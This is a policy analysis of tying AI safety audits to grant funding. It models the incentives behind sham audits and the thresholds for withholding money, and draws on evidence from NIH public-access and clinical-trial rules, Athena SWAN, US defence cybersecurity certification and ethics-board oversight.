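| Grant | Chance of withholding above which a genuine audit beats none | Share of shams the funder must detect for a genuine audit to beat a sham |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 50% | 90% |
| $5 million | 10% | 18% |
| $20 million | 2.5% | 4.5% |

The thresholds also depend on how much the company expects to lose from an honest audit. If it expected to lose $2 million in repairs and lawsuits, the thresholds for a $5 million grant would rise to 44% and 86%. The condition is therefore weakest for the recipients whose systems most need examining. If the funder reimbursed the fee for whichever audit the company bought, the share of sham audits the funder had to detect would fall only from 18% to 12%, because the company would still want to avoid the $300,000 loss from an honest report.

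US grant agencies enforce administrative requirements more readily than substantive ones. Eloise Pasachoff's *Federal Grant Rules and Realities in the Intergovernmental Administrative State* describes a "massive enforcement structure" for the administrative side of federal grants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Blank Checks for Black Boxes* (2025), a policy memo on AI grants, reports that agencies claw back money over procedural faults but almost never withhold it when recipients break a grant's substantive requirements. An agency that works this way would probably pursue a recipient for failing to submit an audit report, but accept a bad report if one were submitted.

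### Four forms of condition

A funder can attach an audit requirement at different points in a grant. An eligibility rule applies before the award, and a payment hold before an instalment. A clawback recovers money already paid, and exclusion from future funding affects the recipient's next application.

| Form | What happens if the funder takes no action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rule | The applicant receives nothing | It cannot cover a system that does not exist yet |
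| Payment hold | The recipient waits for its money | The recipient can try a sham first and replace it if caught |
| Clawback | The recipient keeps the money | The recipient may have spent it |
| Exclusion from future funding | The recipient can apply again | It means little to a recipient that wants no further grants |

US federal agencies can already use most of these penalties. The eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance*, part of the government's general grant rules, allows an agency to temporarily withhold payments, refuse to cover particular costs, end the award, withhold new awards, or start proceedings to bar the recipient from federal funding. The agency must first decide that milder measures, such as extra conditions on the grant, cannot fix the problem. Even then, the agency is allowed but not required to act, so the recipient still has to guess how likely a penalty is.

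An eligibility rule is the easiest to enforce, because the funder has not yet committed to a project and has other applicants to choose from. But applicants must pay for an audit before they know whether they will win. With a one-in-ten chance of a $5 million grant, the application is worth $500,000 on average, which is what the audit costs the company in the example. Applicants with poorer odds would stay away. The funder can avoid this by asking only its provisional winners for an audit. If the grant will pay for a new system, the funder also needs a later check.

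A payment hold can cover that later work, and it puts pressure on the recipient while it still needs the money. However, in the model, a company caught with a sham loses the grant for good. Under an ordinary hold, the company could instead commission a genuine audit and collect the money late. Its expected cost would be $50,000 for the sham plus half the combined cost of a genuine audit and the delay, even if the funder detected every sham. The delay would have to cost the company more than $400,000 before a genuine audit from the start became the cheaper choice. A hold therefore works well against missing reports but needs a further penalty to deter shams.

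Clawbacks can supply that penalty even when a funder discovers a sham long after the last payment. US agencies recover misspent money by demanding repayment or by deducting it from the next year's grant (Pasachoff, 2014, *Agency Enforcement of Spending Clause Statutes*). A deduction is easier but works only if the recipient has a grant the next year. A young firm that has spent everything on salaries and computing may have nothing to repay with. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025), a study of AI in US federal grants, notes that agencies can recover money when recipients stray from a grant's goals but rarely do.

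Exclusion from future funding is a stronger incentive for recipients that expect to receive more of it. A university laboratory that depends on grants could lose far more from a ban than from one missed instalment, while a start-up about to raise private capital might not care about a ban.

The funder should put the condition in the original terms, whichever form it takes, because agencies can rarely add rules once funding begins, as Bateyko and Levy point out. For example, the US housing department paid for security cameras in public housing, and some officials used them with facial recognition to track tenants. This broke no rule of the grant, and the department could ban such surveillance only in future grants.

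### Why funders pay anyway

Even a 10% chance of withholding may be hard to achieve, because foreign aid donors have often failed to make their threats believable. The World Bank almost never cancels a programme, even when the recipient has obviously broken its terms, according to Berlinschi (2014). Kenya made the same promise about agricultural policy in five successive World Bank loan agreements, never kept it and received the money each time, as Owen Barder recounts in *Can aid create incentives for politicians in developing countries?*.

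Economists attribute part of donors' failure to enforce aid conditions to the Samaritan's dilemma. A donor that cares about poor people will hurt them by withholding aid, and the recipient government knows it. The more the donor cares, the less believable its threat becomes. A health ministry that funds a medical AI project faces the same problem. If it stops paying when the audit deadline passes, patients may wait longer for a useful tool, researchers may lose their jobs and the ministry's programme may look like a failure. The ministry wants the recipient to believe the threat before the deadline, but it has little to gain from carrying it out afterwards unless other recipients are watching.

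Budget rules also give donors a self-interested reason to release aid. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, explains that donors usually commit money to a project first and decide later whether to release it. By then the money typically has no other use, and an agency that doesn't spend it may get a smaller budget the following year. Many country departments at Sida, Sweden's aid agency, made as much as 40% of their annual payments in the last two months of the budget cycle. Svensson also examined 200 structural adjustment programmes, which tied aid to economic reform, and found no correlation between a government's reforms and the share of the promised money it received.

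Audit conditions should be easier to enforce than requirements that a government reform its economy, which can lead to years of argument over whether the government has complied. A funder can easily tell whether a recipient has submitted an audit report, but this advantage disappears when they disagree about whether the report is a sham.

Donors would have more reason to withhold money if another recipient could use it. Svensson (2003) proposed in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done About It?* that donors commit a sum to a group of countries and divide it according to performance. He considered several objections, including that recipients might collude, their income might become less predictable, and donor agency managers might resist losing discretion. An AI funder could adapt the idea by promising $50 million to ten laboratories and sharing any withheld money among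 those that filed their audits. It should not rank the laboratories by their audit results, because they would then lose more money for honest findings and have more reason to arrange sham audits.

### Pasachoff's defence of cutting off funds

Pasachoff, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues that US agencies should threaten to cut off grants more often. Her article is about federal grants to states and local governments, and part of it concerns the states' constitutional position, which matters less for a company or a private university. Her replies to practical objections apply more widely.

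Critics' main objection is that cutting off a grant hurts the people it is meant to help. Pasachoff answers that an agency can withhold part of a grant, or pause it until the recipient complies, and that some programmes let the agency give the money to other recipients. Recovering misspent funds also takes money away from services, yet people rarely object to it. She also argues that if recipients know the agency will never withhold money, they can keep providing a poor service, and the beneficiaries are stuck with it. A believable threat to withhold may improve the service without the agency ever stopping a payment.

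This reply is convincing when the requirement protects the same people who would suffer from the cut-off, such as patients whose hospital uses an untested diagnostic system. It is less convincing for an audit of catastrophic risk, because the patients or students who benefit from a project may gain little from such an audit. The funder would be asking them to accept the harm of a cut-off for everyone else's safety. That might still be right, but the funder could not justify the cut-off by saying it benefits those patients or students.

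Critics also doubt that agencies will make the threat seriously, because grant officers see their job as giving money out, work closely with recipients and may later want jobs with them. Pasachoff replies that inspectors general and civil-rights offices see enforcement as their job, and that even ordinary grant offices routinely enforce financial rules. She suggests separating the staff who advise recipients from the staff who monitor them. Politicians may lobby for a recipient in their district, but they can do the same when an agency sues or fines someone. Other politicians may also want the money to go elsewhere.

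Pasachoff concedes there is little empirical evidence about what agency officials believe. Her replies show that funding cut-offs could work under better arrangements, but give little idea of how often a typical agency would carry one out.

She would reserve cut-offs for recipients that refuse to comply, dispute what the terms require or keep failing without a good excuse. She also thinks cut-offs work better for tasks within the recipient's control than for results nobody knows how to guarantee. Commissioning an audit is usually within a recipient's control, if it can find an auditor. For administrative lapses, however, she would start with closer supervision and later withhold only administrative money. Her argument therefore gives little support for stopping a $5 million research grant if the funder treats the audit as paperwork. The funder would have a better case if its terms made the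 audit part of the funded work.

Cut-offs have become much more common in the United States since Pasachoff wrote. In 2025 the Trump administration terminated or froze more than 3,800 grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation, according to Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*. Grant Witness, which tracks the cuts, estimates that nearly 5,800 NIH grants have been disrupted since March 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal (2026). Court orders and settlements have helped to restore about 4,550 of them. Higher Ed Dive reports that the judge in Harvard's case found the administration had not taken the proper steps before withdrawing the money.

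These cuts show that agencies can stop payments on a large scale, but the administration made most of them to change its funding priorities, so they provide little evidence of what would happen to a recipient that missed an audit. They may even weaken the incentive to comply. If the company in the example had a 20% chance of losing its grant for unrelated reasons, an audit could protect the grant only in the other 80% of cases, and the chance of withholding needed to justify the audit would rise from 10% to 12.5%.

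### Smaller, automatic holds

Pasachoff recommends that Congress specify what percentage of a grant a recipient can lose for each kind of violation. Agencies would be more willing to impose a limited cut, and recipients would take the threat more seriously. In the model, a 5% chance of losing the whole $5 million costs the company $250,000 on average, too little to make it buy an audit, while a 90% chance of losing one $1 million instalment costs it $900,000 on average, which is enough.

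A funder could go further than Pasachoff proposes and make the hold automatic. Its payment system would release the instalment only when staff had recorded the audit report, and an official would have to sign a written exception to pay without one. The grant officer would no longer have to choose to punish a colleague in the field, and anyone pressing for an exception would need to find an official willing to sign it.

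Pasachoff acknowledges that recipients may treat a small cut as a fine and carry on. A small hold also does little to deter sham audits. With only $1 million at stake, the funder would have to detect 90% of them, as the table of grant sizes shows. The funder would do better to use a modest automatic hold for missing reports and keep heavier penalties, such as recovering the whole grant and excluding the recipient from future funding, for proven shams. These need a person's judgement and a fair hearing, so they cannot be automatic.

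### What the model leaves out

A recipient can refuse the money. Pasachoff notes that when a court ordered the District of Columbia to comply with the conditions of a federal grant for homeless children's education, the city stopped taking the grant. A company has more alternatives than a city. If an investor would provide the same $5 million on terms that cost the company $400,000 more than the grant, the company would turn down the grant rather than spend $500,000 on an audit and its consequences. A company that refuses a grant therefore loses only what the grant is worth beyond the next best source of money, which may be far less than its face value. For a large frontier developer under the Illinois law, even the full $5 million is less than 1% of a year's revenue. The companies most likely to refuse are those that can easily raise money elsewhere and those that expect the worst findings.

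The model also assumes that the funder never mistakes a genuine audit for a sham. If it sometimes did, honest recipients would risk losing their grants too, so a genuine audit would be worth less to them. The incentive then depends on the gap between the share of shams the funder catches and the share of genuine audits it wrongly rejects. In the $5 million example, that gap must exceed 18 percentage points for a genuine audit to be the better choice. If the funder caught 25% of shams but rejected 10% of genuine audits, the company would still do better with a sham.

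Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. Some recipients want to know whether their systems are dangerous, and some would never buy a sham audit, out of shame or fear of prosecution for fraud. An audit can also reveal faults that would have cost more to fix later. A small laboratory with only one grant might comply even if it thought there was just a 3% chance that the funder would withhold the money, because losing the grant would close it.

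## Do recipients comply when funders withhold money?

Funders have long tied money to requirements other than AI audits, and some of their experience tests the incentive model. Recipients have mostly done what their funder could easily check, but there is far less evidence that the conditions improve the practices that the paperwork is meant to document. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, has enforced two of its grant conditions more strictly over time, so compliance can be compared before and after. Much of the improvement in compliance came before NIH held back any money. British medical schools once needed a gender-equality award to compete for certain research money, and US defence contractors increasingly need a cybersecurity certificate. These conditions resemble an AI audit more closely than NIH's do, because an outsider judges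 whether the recipient meets a standard.

### Public access to NIH-funded papers

In 2005 NIH asked the researchers it funds to deposit their accepted papers in PubMed Central, its free online archive. NIH (2009) reported that it collected 19% of the papers it wanted under this voluntary policy. Congress then made deposit compulsory, and from April 2008 every NIH grant required papers to be free to read within 12 months of publication. The rate rose to an estimated 56% in the first five months.

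NIH did not routinely delay money to enforce its open-access policy, but it made gaps in compliance visible by requiring researchers to give a paper's archive number whenever they cited it in an application or progress report. When Poynder (2012) asked whether NIH could enforce the policy, the agency replied that it could act against grantees but would generally let them correct the problem first. Grant reports in *NIH To Enforce OA Policy* that about 75% of eligible papers were reaching the archive by then.

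NIH (2012) then announced a payment hold for awards starting on or after 1 July 2013. Most NIH grants last several years, and the agency releases each year's money after a progress report. If a report listed a paper that had not been deposited, it triggered an automatic email, and NIH would not process the next award until the researcher deposited the paper or gave a satisfactory explanation, such as the death of its only author.

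Researchers responded before NIH began withholding money. In May 2013, authors approved more than 10,000 manuscripts for the archive, compared with a monthly average of 5,100 in 2011–12 (Price, 2013, *NIH Sees Surge in Open-Access Manuscripts*). NIH had estimated that its grants produce about 80,000 papers a year, or 6,700 a month, so many of the May manuscripts were probably old papers submitted to meet the deadline. The compliance rate rose much less, from 75% to 82% by April 2014 (Physics Today, 2014, *Funding agencies punish researchers who don’t comply with open-access policy*).

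The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, began enforcing its own policy at about the same time. According to Bio-IT World's *Wellcome Trust Gets Tough With Grantees Who Spurn Open Access* (2012), it said it would withhold the last payment of a grant, typically 10% of the total, and would judge a researcher's later applications without counting papers that were not freely available. Physics Today reports that Wellcome withheld 63 payments in a year and that compliance rose from 55% to 69%. At both funders, the share of papers that broke the rule fell by a little under a third. However, neither funder had a control group, open-access publishing was spreading anyway, and NIH had introduced better tools for tracking papers just before its hold.

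NIH's hold delayed many grants, but apparently not for long. The University of Maryland told its researchers that, according to NIH, public-access problems had delayed about 20% of continuation awards. *Overdue Grant Renewals at NIH and AHRQ* (Grant Witness, 2026) reports that NIH makes about 50,000 such renewals a year and that, before 2025, fewer than 1,000 a year were more than 60 days late for any reason. If the 20% applied across the agency, the hold delayed around 10,000 awards a year, and nearly all of those delays ended within two months. This is a rough comparison because the figures come from different years, but short delays are plausible because a researcher can usually meet the requirement by uploading a file.

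### Funders that check and funders that do not

In 2018 the information scientists Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto compared 12 funders in North America and Europe, whose open-access rules covered about 1.3 million papers. Winter's *Compliance with Open Access Policy in Canada* reports their results. About two thirds of the papers were free to read, but the rate was about 90% for NIH and Wellcome and 23% for Canada's social science and humanities council. Rates varied by funder even within the same discipline, so Larivière and Sugimoto concluded that the funder mattered more than the habits of the field.

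Canada's three federal research agencies have a similar rule, but University Affairs' *Canada is lagging in open access* reports that nobody can verify compliance in practice and that researchers face no concrete penalty. University Affairs' *Catching up on open access* describes a study by Leigh-Ann Butler, then a master's student, of more than 250,000 papers by Canadian authors from 2015 to 2018. She found that 46% of all the papers were free to read, compared with 48% of the roughly 100,000 that credited federal agency funding. These figures put the rate for the other papers at about 45%, so under the unenforced rule the funded papers were ahead by about three percentage points.

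Medical papers are more often free to read than papers in other fields, so the fairest Canadian comparison for NIH is the federal health research agency. Its rate was almost 65%, still about 25 points below NIH's.

Penalties may not explain the whole gap. Larivière and Sugimoto thought large-scale infrastructure mattered most, and NIH had a well-run archive that its researchers already used. But an archive alone was clearly not enough, because Canada had a version of PubMed Central too, and Winter notes that that archive closed in 2018 after receiving only 4% of the studies the health agency funded. NIH and Wellcome also required researchers to supply a link to each paper, and we can't separate the effects of that check and the penalty behind it using this comparison.

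The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Federal Research* (2026) that 87% of the papers NIH helped to fund from 2015 to 2024 are publicly accessible. This is still the highest share among nine agencies, but it includes papers that publishers made free for their own reasons.

### Clinical trial results

Depositing a paper takes a researcher little effort and rarely embarrasses anyone. Publishing the results of a failed drug trial can lower a company's share price and damage a scientist's reputation, so trial reporting is a harder test of compliance and a better guide to how organizations facing audits might behave.

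A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to post their results on the public database ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing. If a federal grant helped fund the trial, the agency that made the grant must verify that the results have been submitted before it releases any remaining money or a future grant to the same grantee. If results are missing, the agency must give the grantee 30 days' notice to submit them before it withholds money. NIH later extended the reporting requirement to every trial it funds and wrote it into its grant terms.

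NIH rarely withheld money when clinical trial results were overdue. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial Results Were Reported* (2022) covered all 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 or 2020. Researchers had reported 35 on time and 12 late, and had not reported the other 25. Of the 37 researchers who reported late or not at all, 21 started another NIH-funded trial before submitting the overdue results. An NIH official explained that staff preferred to work with universities because withholding money would have halted funding to the entire institution.

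Half of the 72 trials took place in NIH's own laboratories and half at outside institutions. NIH sent its own scientists reminders before the deadline and sent notices to 15 of the 16 who missed it. It sent a notice to only one of the 21 outside researchers who missed the deadline.

| | NIH's own trials | Trials at outside institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Reported on time | 20 | 15 |
| Reported late | 11 | 1 |
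| Not reported | 5 | 20 |

NIH's own scientists eventually reported 86% of their trials, compared with 44% for outside researchers. Reminders cannot explain the whole difference, because NIH employees have other reasons to answer a notice. Still, the two groups differed only slightly in how often they reported on time and much more in how often they eventually reported, as one would expect if most reminders came after the deadline.

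In 2022, NIH began requiring outside researchers to prove that they had registered and reported their trials before they could file the annual progress report that releases the next year's money. It also told two of its own scientists that it would not approve any more of their research until they complied. Between July and November 2022, NIH brought 235 outside researchers into compliance with the registration and reporting rules, according to Harvard Catalyst's *NIH Toughens Enforcement of Delayed Clinical Trials Reporting*, reprinted from *Science*. In March 2023, NIH announced that outside researchers had reported results for 96% of 530 trials with results due from 2020 to 2022, though only 37% had met the one-year deadline.

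The rise from 44% to 96% probably exaggerates what the new procedures achieved. The inspector general checked the database again in February 2022, before most of the changes, and found that 14 of the 25 missing results had arrived and that one trial no longer had to report. That put the rate for the original trials at 86%. Some of those researchers may have reported because they knew about the audit, and others may have just been slow.

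The figures on speed have a similar weakness. *NIH crack down*, by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for trial reporting, credits NIH's new controls with cutting the median time to publish results from 740 days in 2020 to 400 days in 2022. The share published within a year rose from 29% to 41%. But the controls began partway through 2022, and the figure for 2020 is based on few trials. Informa Connect's *NIH mulls "enforcement actions" for firms that miss trial result publication timelines* reports that 16 trials met the deadline in 2020, which implies a total of about 56. It also gives the 2022 share as 45% rather than 41%.

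NIH made these gains while withholding very little money. As of GAO's 2023 review, NIH had one officer monitoring registration and reporting on its grants and had not suspended any funding, TranspariMED notes. Late registration did not improve, with researchers registering 16% to 18% of NIH-funded trials late in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2022, according to GAO's *NIH Biomedical Research*. Till Bruckner, who founded TranspariMED, wants NIH to cut off funding to a whole institution once, and predicts that this would solve 95% of the problem. A university that feared such a cut would police its own researchers, but NIH had that power for 15 years and never found a case serious enough to use it.

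Trials without NIH money show how well sponsors report results when fines are the only threat. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can seek penalties from sponsors that do not report. *Strengthening the FDA’s Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) cited estimates that more than 30% of trials had no results posted. According to BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public*, the FDA's own analysis in spring 2026 put the figure at 29.6%. The FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, and in October it sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). The two estimates may not cover the same trials, but they give no sign of progress in five years.

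NIH's 4% and the FDA's 30% are not directly comparable either, because some of the trials on the FDA's list had public funding and academic researchers have less to lose from a failed drug than its manufacturer. The Milken Institute has stronger evidence for the grant condition. It looked at how often trials reported one required item, the demographic make-up of their participants. The federal reporting rule and NIH's grant policy took effect at almost the same time in 2017. Reporting then improved across all trials, but much faster in those with NIH funding.

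Clinical trial sponsors often report results quickly once someone asks. CenterWatch's *FDA Should Get Far More Aggressive About Clinical Trial Reporting, Study Says* reports that sponsors posted results a median of three weeks after receiving a preliminary FDA notice. The study found only 58 such notices, although almost 3,000 trials may have been missing results. Many sponsors had evidently not reported because nobody had asked them to, rather than because of cost or secrecy.

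### Athena SWAN and medical research money

The Athena SWAN charter, which began in 2005, gives British universities and their departments bronze, silver or gold awards for advancing women's careers. To apply, a department collects data on its staff, writes a self-assessment and draws up an action plan. A panel of academics and equality specialists judges the application. Bronze requires a credible plan, while silver requires evidence of progress.

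In July 2011 Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer, told medical schools that the National Institute for Health Research did not expect to shortlist any of them for its next round of biomedical research centres unless the school held at least a silver award. She announced this eligibility rule five years before the 2016 competition, which awarded £816 million to 20 centres, each a partnership between a university and a hospital trust.

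Few medical schools had an award in 2011. Applications then rose steeply, and most schools held an award by the time of the competition. Medical schools had been slow to join before the announcement, and the timing makes it hard to attribute the rise to anything else. However, universities were also under pressure from staff, and the charter was growing in other subjects that had no such funding at stake.

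It is less clear whether women's careers improved as a result. Ovseiko and colleagues argued in the *BMJ* in 2020 that the incentive had worked, because women held more of the middle-ranking leadership posts in the research centres and controlled a larger share of their funding than before, but they had no comparison group of centres without the incentive. The economist Ian Gregory-Smith compared medical schools in a 2018 study in the *British Journal of Industrial Relations*. He found that women's careers had improved across the sector, but they had not improved more at schools that embraced the charter early, so he could not clearly credit the charter.

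Gregory-Smith's result means that a funder could not treat the award as proof of better prospects for women. The awards may still have had value, because every school faced the same incentive after 2011, and schools without an award may have been improving in order to win one. Caffrey and colleagues found in a 2016 study in *BMJ Open* that women were doing a disproportionate share of the work of applying. An independent review for Advance HE, the charity that runs the charter, reported in March 2020 that the process was burdensome and that many participants doubted the panels' consistency.

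The funding link had taken five years to come into force, and it ended that September after a single competition. In a plan to cut research bureaucracy, the government objected to funders requiring membership of voluntary schemes such as Athena SWAN, and the institute dropped its requirement at once. It still expected applicants to show a commitment to equality, but no longer required outside confirmation. Ministers thought the paperwork was too burdensome, but the institute had not found that the awards were shams or that medical schools had stopped complying.

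### Cybersecurity in US defence contracts

The US Defense Department moved from self-certification to outside assessment. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information have had to follow 110 security requirements published by a federal standards institute. The requirements cover passwords, network access and responses to intrusions, among other things. At first, contractors declared their own compliance, and a wrong declaration had few consequences apart from the risk of a fraud suit.

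The department's inspector general examined a small group of contractors in 2019 and found that they did not consistently use multifactor authentication, enforce strong passwords or fix known weaknesses. The contracting offices had no process for checking whether they did. From late 2020 contractors had to assess their own compliance and file a score between −203 and 110, where 110 means full compliance. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors for CyberSheath, 87% had a score below 70. CyberSheath sells compliance services and so benefits from findings of poor compliance, but the contractors had scored themselves, and their contracts had already required them to meet the standard for several years.

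Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the US Department of Defense makes a valid assessment a condition of winning a contract. It began the phase-in on 10 November 2025, mainly with self-assessments that a senior company official must affirm. Under the rule, the second phase would start on 10 November 2026, when the department would begin to require certificates from outside assessors for contracts that involve more sensitive information. Contractors must repeat the assessment every three years. Officials may postpone the requirement to a later option period in an individual contract, and the last phase is not due until November 2028. It is therefore too early to compare security before and after outside certification.

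There are too few assessors. The department estimated that more than 76,000 companies would eventually need an outside certificate. In autumn 2025 the programme's accreditation body had authorised fewer than 100 assessment firms, which had issued only a few hundred certificates. If 100 firms had to assess 76,000 companies every three years, each would have to complete about 250 assessments a year, or roughly five a week. Firms can hire more staff and new ones can enter, but during a shortage the department must delay contracts, grant exceptions or accept hurried work. The department had years to prepare and started with a detailed list of requirements, and frontier AI safety still lacks such a list.

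### How far the results carry over to AI audits

The four conditions required funders to check very different things, and each check left something important unknown.

| Condition | What the funder can check easily | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Public access to papers | The paper is in the archive | Whether the research is sound |
| Trial reporting | The results are in the database, with no obvious errors | Whether the trial was well run and honestly analysed |
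| Athena SWAN | The school holds a silver award | Whether women's prospects have improved |
| Defence cybersecurity | The contractor holds a valid certificate | Whether its defences work between assessments |

The gap in the last column hardly matters for papers. NIH wanted the public to be able to read the research, and a paper in the archive achieves that even if the research is poor, but an audit report is of no use if the audit was a sham.

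The NIH figures are therefore evidence about whether audits would take place. They suggest that a clear requirement, a place to record compliance and a routine check can produce most of the compliance, and that withholding payment can add some of the rest. They probably overstate what an AI funder could expect, because a researcher can deposit a paper in an afternoon, while an audit may take months and cost as much as a salary. Trial reporting is a closer parallel because the results can hurt the person who must publish them. The funder in that case obtained nearly all the reports, but most were late. Doctors can still use a late trial result, but an audit that arrives a year late may describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

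Of the four cases, only Athena SWAN has a completed record of funding that depended on an outsider's judgement. It suggests that recipients will work hard to obtain an award when enough money depends on it, and that funders may never find out what the award is worth. It is a single case, and the assessors relied largely on documents the applicants wrote. An AI auditor who could test the system would have better evidence.

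A funding condition can also change the market for what it requires. Since July 2025 NIH has required papers to be free immediately on publication, and almost all the commercial publishers that GAO interviewed said they would now offer federally funded authors only paid options. GAO estimates that the nine agencies' yearly spending on these charges could rise from about $295 million in 2024 to as much as $937 million. It also heard concerns that journals paid per article may lower their standards to publish more. If thousands of grant recipients needed an audit report by the same date, auditors could likewise raise their fees, and they could earn more by doing less work on each report and completing more of them.

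There is almost no direct evidence from AI. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) write in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that the big funders behind important AI systems in the global South do not yet require outside evaluation as a condition of funding. They count fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of deployed systems there in a decade, and argue that auditors will appear once funders require and pay for their work. Their organisation, Eticas, does such audits and would benefit. The growth in Athena SWAN applications supports their view that funders' requirements create demand, but the shortage of cybersecurity assessors suggests that supply can lag well behind. Even a completed audit may achieve little. Two of Eticas's three full audits in Latin America were never released, including one of a system that scored 3.9 million children for risk and, according to the auditors, in practice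 detected poverty.

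## How reliable are the reviews that funding conditions have produced?

NIH obtained nearly all the trial results it was due by tightening its grant procedures, but a trial can be badly run even if its results are reported. Similarly, a funder can require an outside review and get one that misses what matters. Three US regimes have run long enough for others to check the reviewers' work. Ethics boards vet research on people, accountants audit organisations that spend federal grants, and private accreditors inspect hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people.

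A "reliable" review may mean one whose verdict a second reviewer would share, one that finds most deficiencies, or one that prevents harm. A review system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Two reviewers who approve everything agree perfectly but find no deficiencies. An inspector can find every missing signature in a hospital's files without making any patient safer, and an auditor can find a real danger that nobody then fixes. Most of the evidence concerns agreement and the detection of deficiencies, because prevented harm is hard to count.

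### Ethics boards for research on people

The US government built its protections for research subjects piece by piece between 1962 and 1991, largely in response to disclosures of dangerous or controversial studies, according to GAO's *Protecting Human Research Subjects*. In 1966 the Public Health Service announced that it would not pay for clinical research unless a committee of the investigator's colleagues had reviewed it. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service had left Black men with syphilis untreated. The Act required organisations applying for health department money for biomedical or behavioural research on people to set up an institutional review board, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023).

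A review board reads the plan for a study before the work begins and can approve it, demand changes or refuse it. The board has at least five members, including a scientist and a non-scientist. A few AI grant programmes have adopted this kind of review. Most boards belong to universities, but commercial boards, which review other organisations' research for a fee, have grown quickly. Their share of FDA-regulated drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021.

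Researchers have learned mostly by accident how much review boards agree, through studies that needed separate approval at each of many sites. Lee Green and colleagues described one such case in *Health Services Research* in 2006. They submitted the same observational study to boards at 43 Veterans Affairs sites. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one rejected it as too risky.

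GAO tested boards more deliberately by sending them a proposal they should have rejected. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that GAO's investigators had invented a company, a researcher with forged credentials and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of FDA's examples of products that pose a significant risk. The investigators sent the plan to three commercial boards. Two asked such thorough questions that the investigators gave up, and a member of one called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board approved it unanimously after minor edits and recorded that the device was "probably very safe". It had not checked the company's false claim that FDA had cleared the device, though it could have done so in FDA's public database. ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identifies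 this board as Coast IRB of Colorado, which later closed.

One failure among three boards is too little evidence to estimate a failure rate, especially since GAO had picked boards with light initial paperwork. The investigators learned more about the funder, the health department. They created a fake ethics board with a website and a mailbox, registered it with the department, and named it in the fake company's application for an "assurance". An institution needs an assurance before it can receive federal money for research on people. The department approved the application. The law required officials to consider whether the named board was adequate, but the director of the responsible office said the office would need more staff to do that. A real company also asked the fake board to approve a new site for a trial of invasive surgery.

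The department had confirmed only that the applicant had named a board. An AI funder that accepts any document titled "independent audit" could be deceived in the same way.

### How often anyone inspects the boards

The FDA completed 1,599 inspections of ethics boards in fiscal years 2010 to 2021, reaching about 13% of the organisations it oversaw each year. The Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees studies funded by the health department, completed 88 in the same period, or about seven a year among more than 1,600 organisations. At that rate, it would need over two centuries to inspect each organisation once. Its compliance division had three or four staff.

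FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 4% of its inspections, while the Office for Human Research Protections found that the board had broken the rules in 52% of its routine inspections. Part of the gap exists because the 4% leaves out lesser violations that FDA asks boards to correct voluntarily. FDA also samples only up to three studies per inspection, while the office sends a team of eight to ten people, who read the files of 30 to 50 studies and watch the board meet. The 52% comes from only 29 routine inspections, which the office did not choose at random. Even so, a funder should hesitate before treating a clean result from a light inspection as evidence that a board follows the rules.

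Both agencies check whether boards follow the regulations. In its most serious cases, FDA most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. Neither agency has measured whether boards protect research subjects, although the health department's inspector general urged them in 1998 to look for ways to do so. Officials discussed possible measures with experts in 2023 and 2024 but adopted none, according to GAO's later updates. In 2024, FDA found that commercial boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each commercial board at least every five years.

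### The funding suspensions around 2000

The health department was once much tougher, and its past enforcement of research ethics provides a precedent for Till Bruckner's proposal that NIH cut off one whole institution over missing trial results. Federal officials suspended federally funded research on people at Duke University's medical centre in May 1999 and at Virginia Commonwealth University in January 2000. In July 2001, a few weeks after Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, they stopped nearly all of that university's federally funded studies on people.

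After promising reforms, Duke regained permission within days, and Hopkins began restarting studies almost as quickly. Other universities hired staff, trained researchers and set up more boards to avoid losing permission too. The sociologist Sarah Babb argues in *Regulating Human Research* (2020) that this crackdown turned ethics review from a task for volunteer academics into the work of a professional compliance bureaucracy.

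The episode is strong evidence that a credible threat to an institution's research money gets its leaders' attention, but weak evidence that research became safer. Nobody measured injuries to research subjects before and after, and much of what officials had criticised was procedural, such as boards approving studies without a proper meeting. A university that fears a suspension will fix whatever inspectors look at, and they mostly looked at records. The pressure also faded, and from 2010 to 2021 the Office for Human Research Protections imposed no restrictions on any board or institution.

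### Audits of federal grant recipients

The Single Audit Act of 1984 is a closer parallel than ethics boards, which review plans, because an AI compliance auditor would examine what a company has already done. The Act requires states, local governments, universities and charities that spend large amounts of federal money to buy an audit every year. The threshold is $1 million for fiscal years that began on or after 1 October 2024, according to an accounting firm's *2025 Compliance Supplement Update*. Recipients submit about 40,000 of these audits a year. The Code of Federal Regulations' *2 CFR Part 200 Subpart F* (2026) sets common standards for them, so that one audit serves every agency that gave the recipient money.

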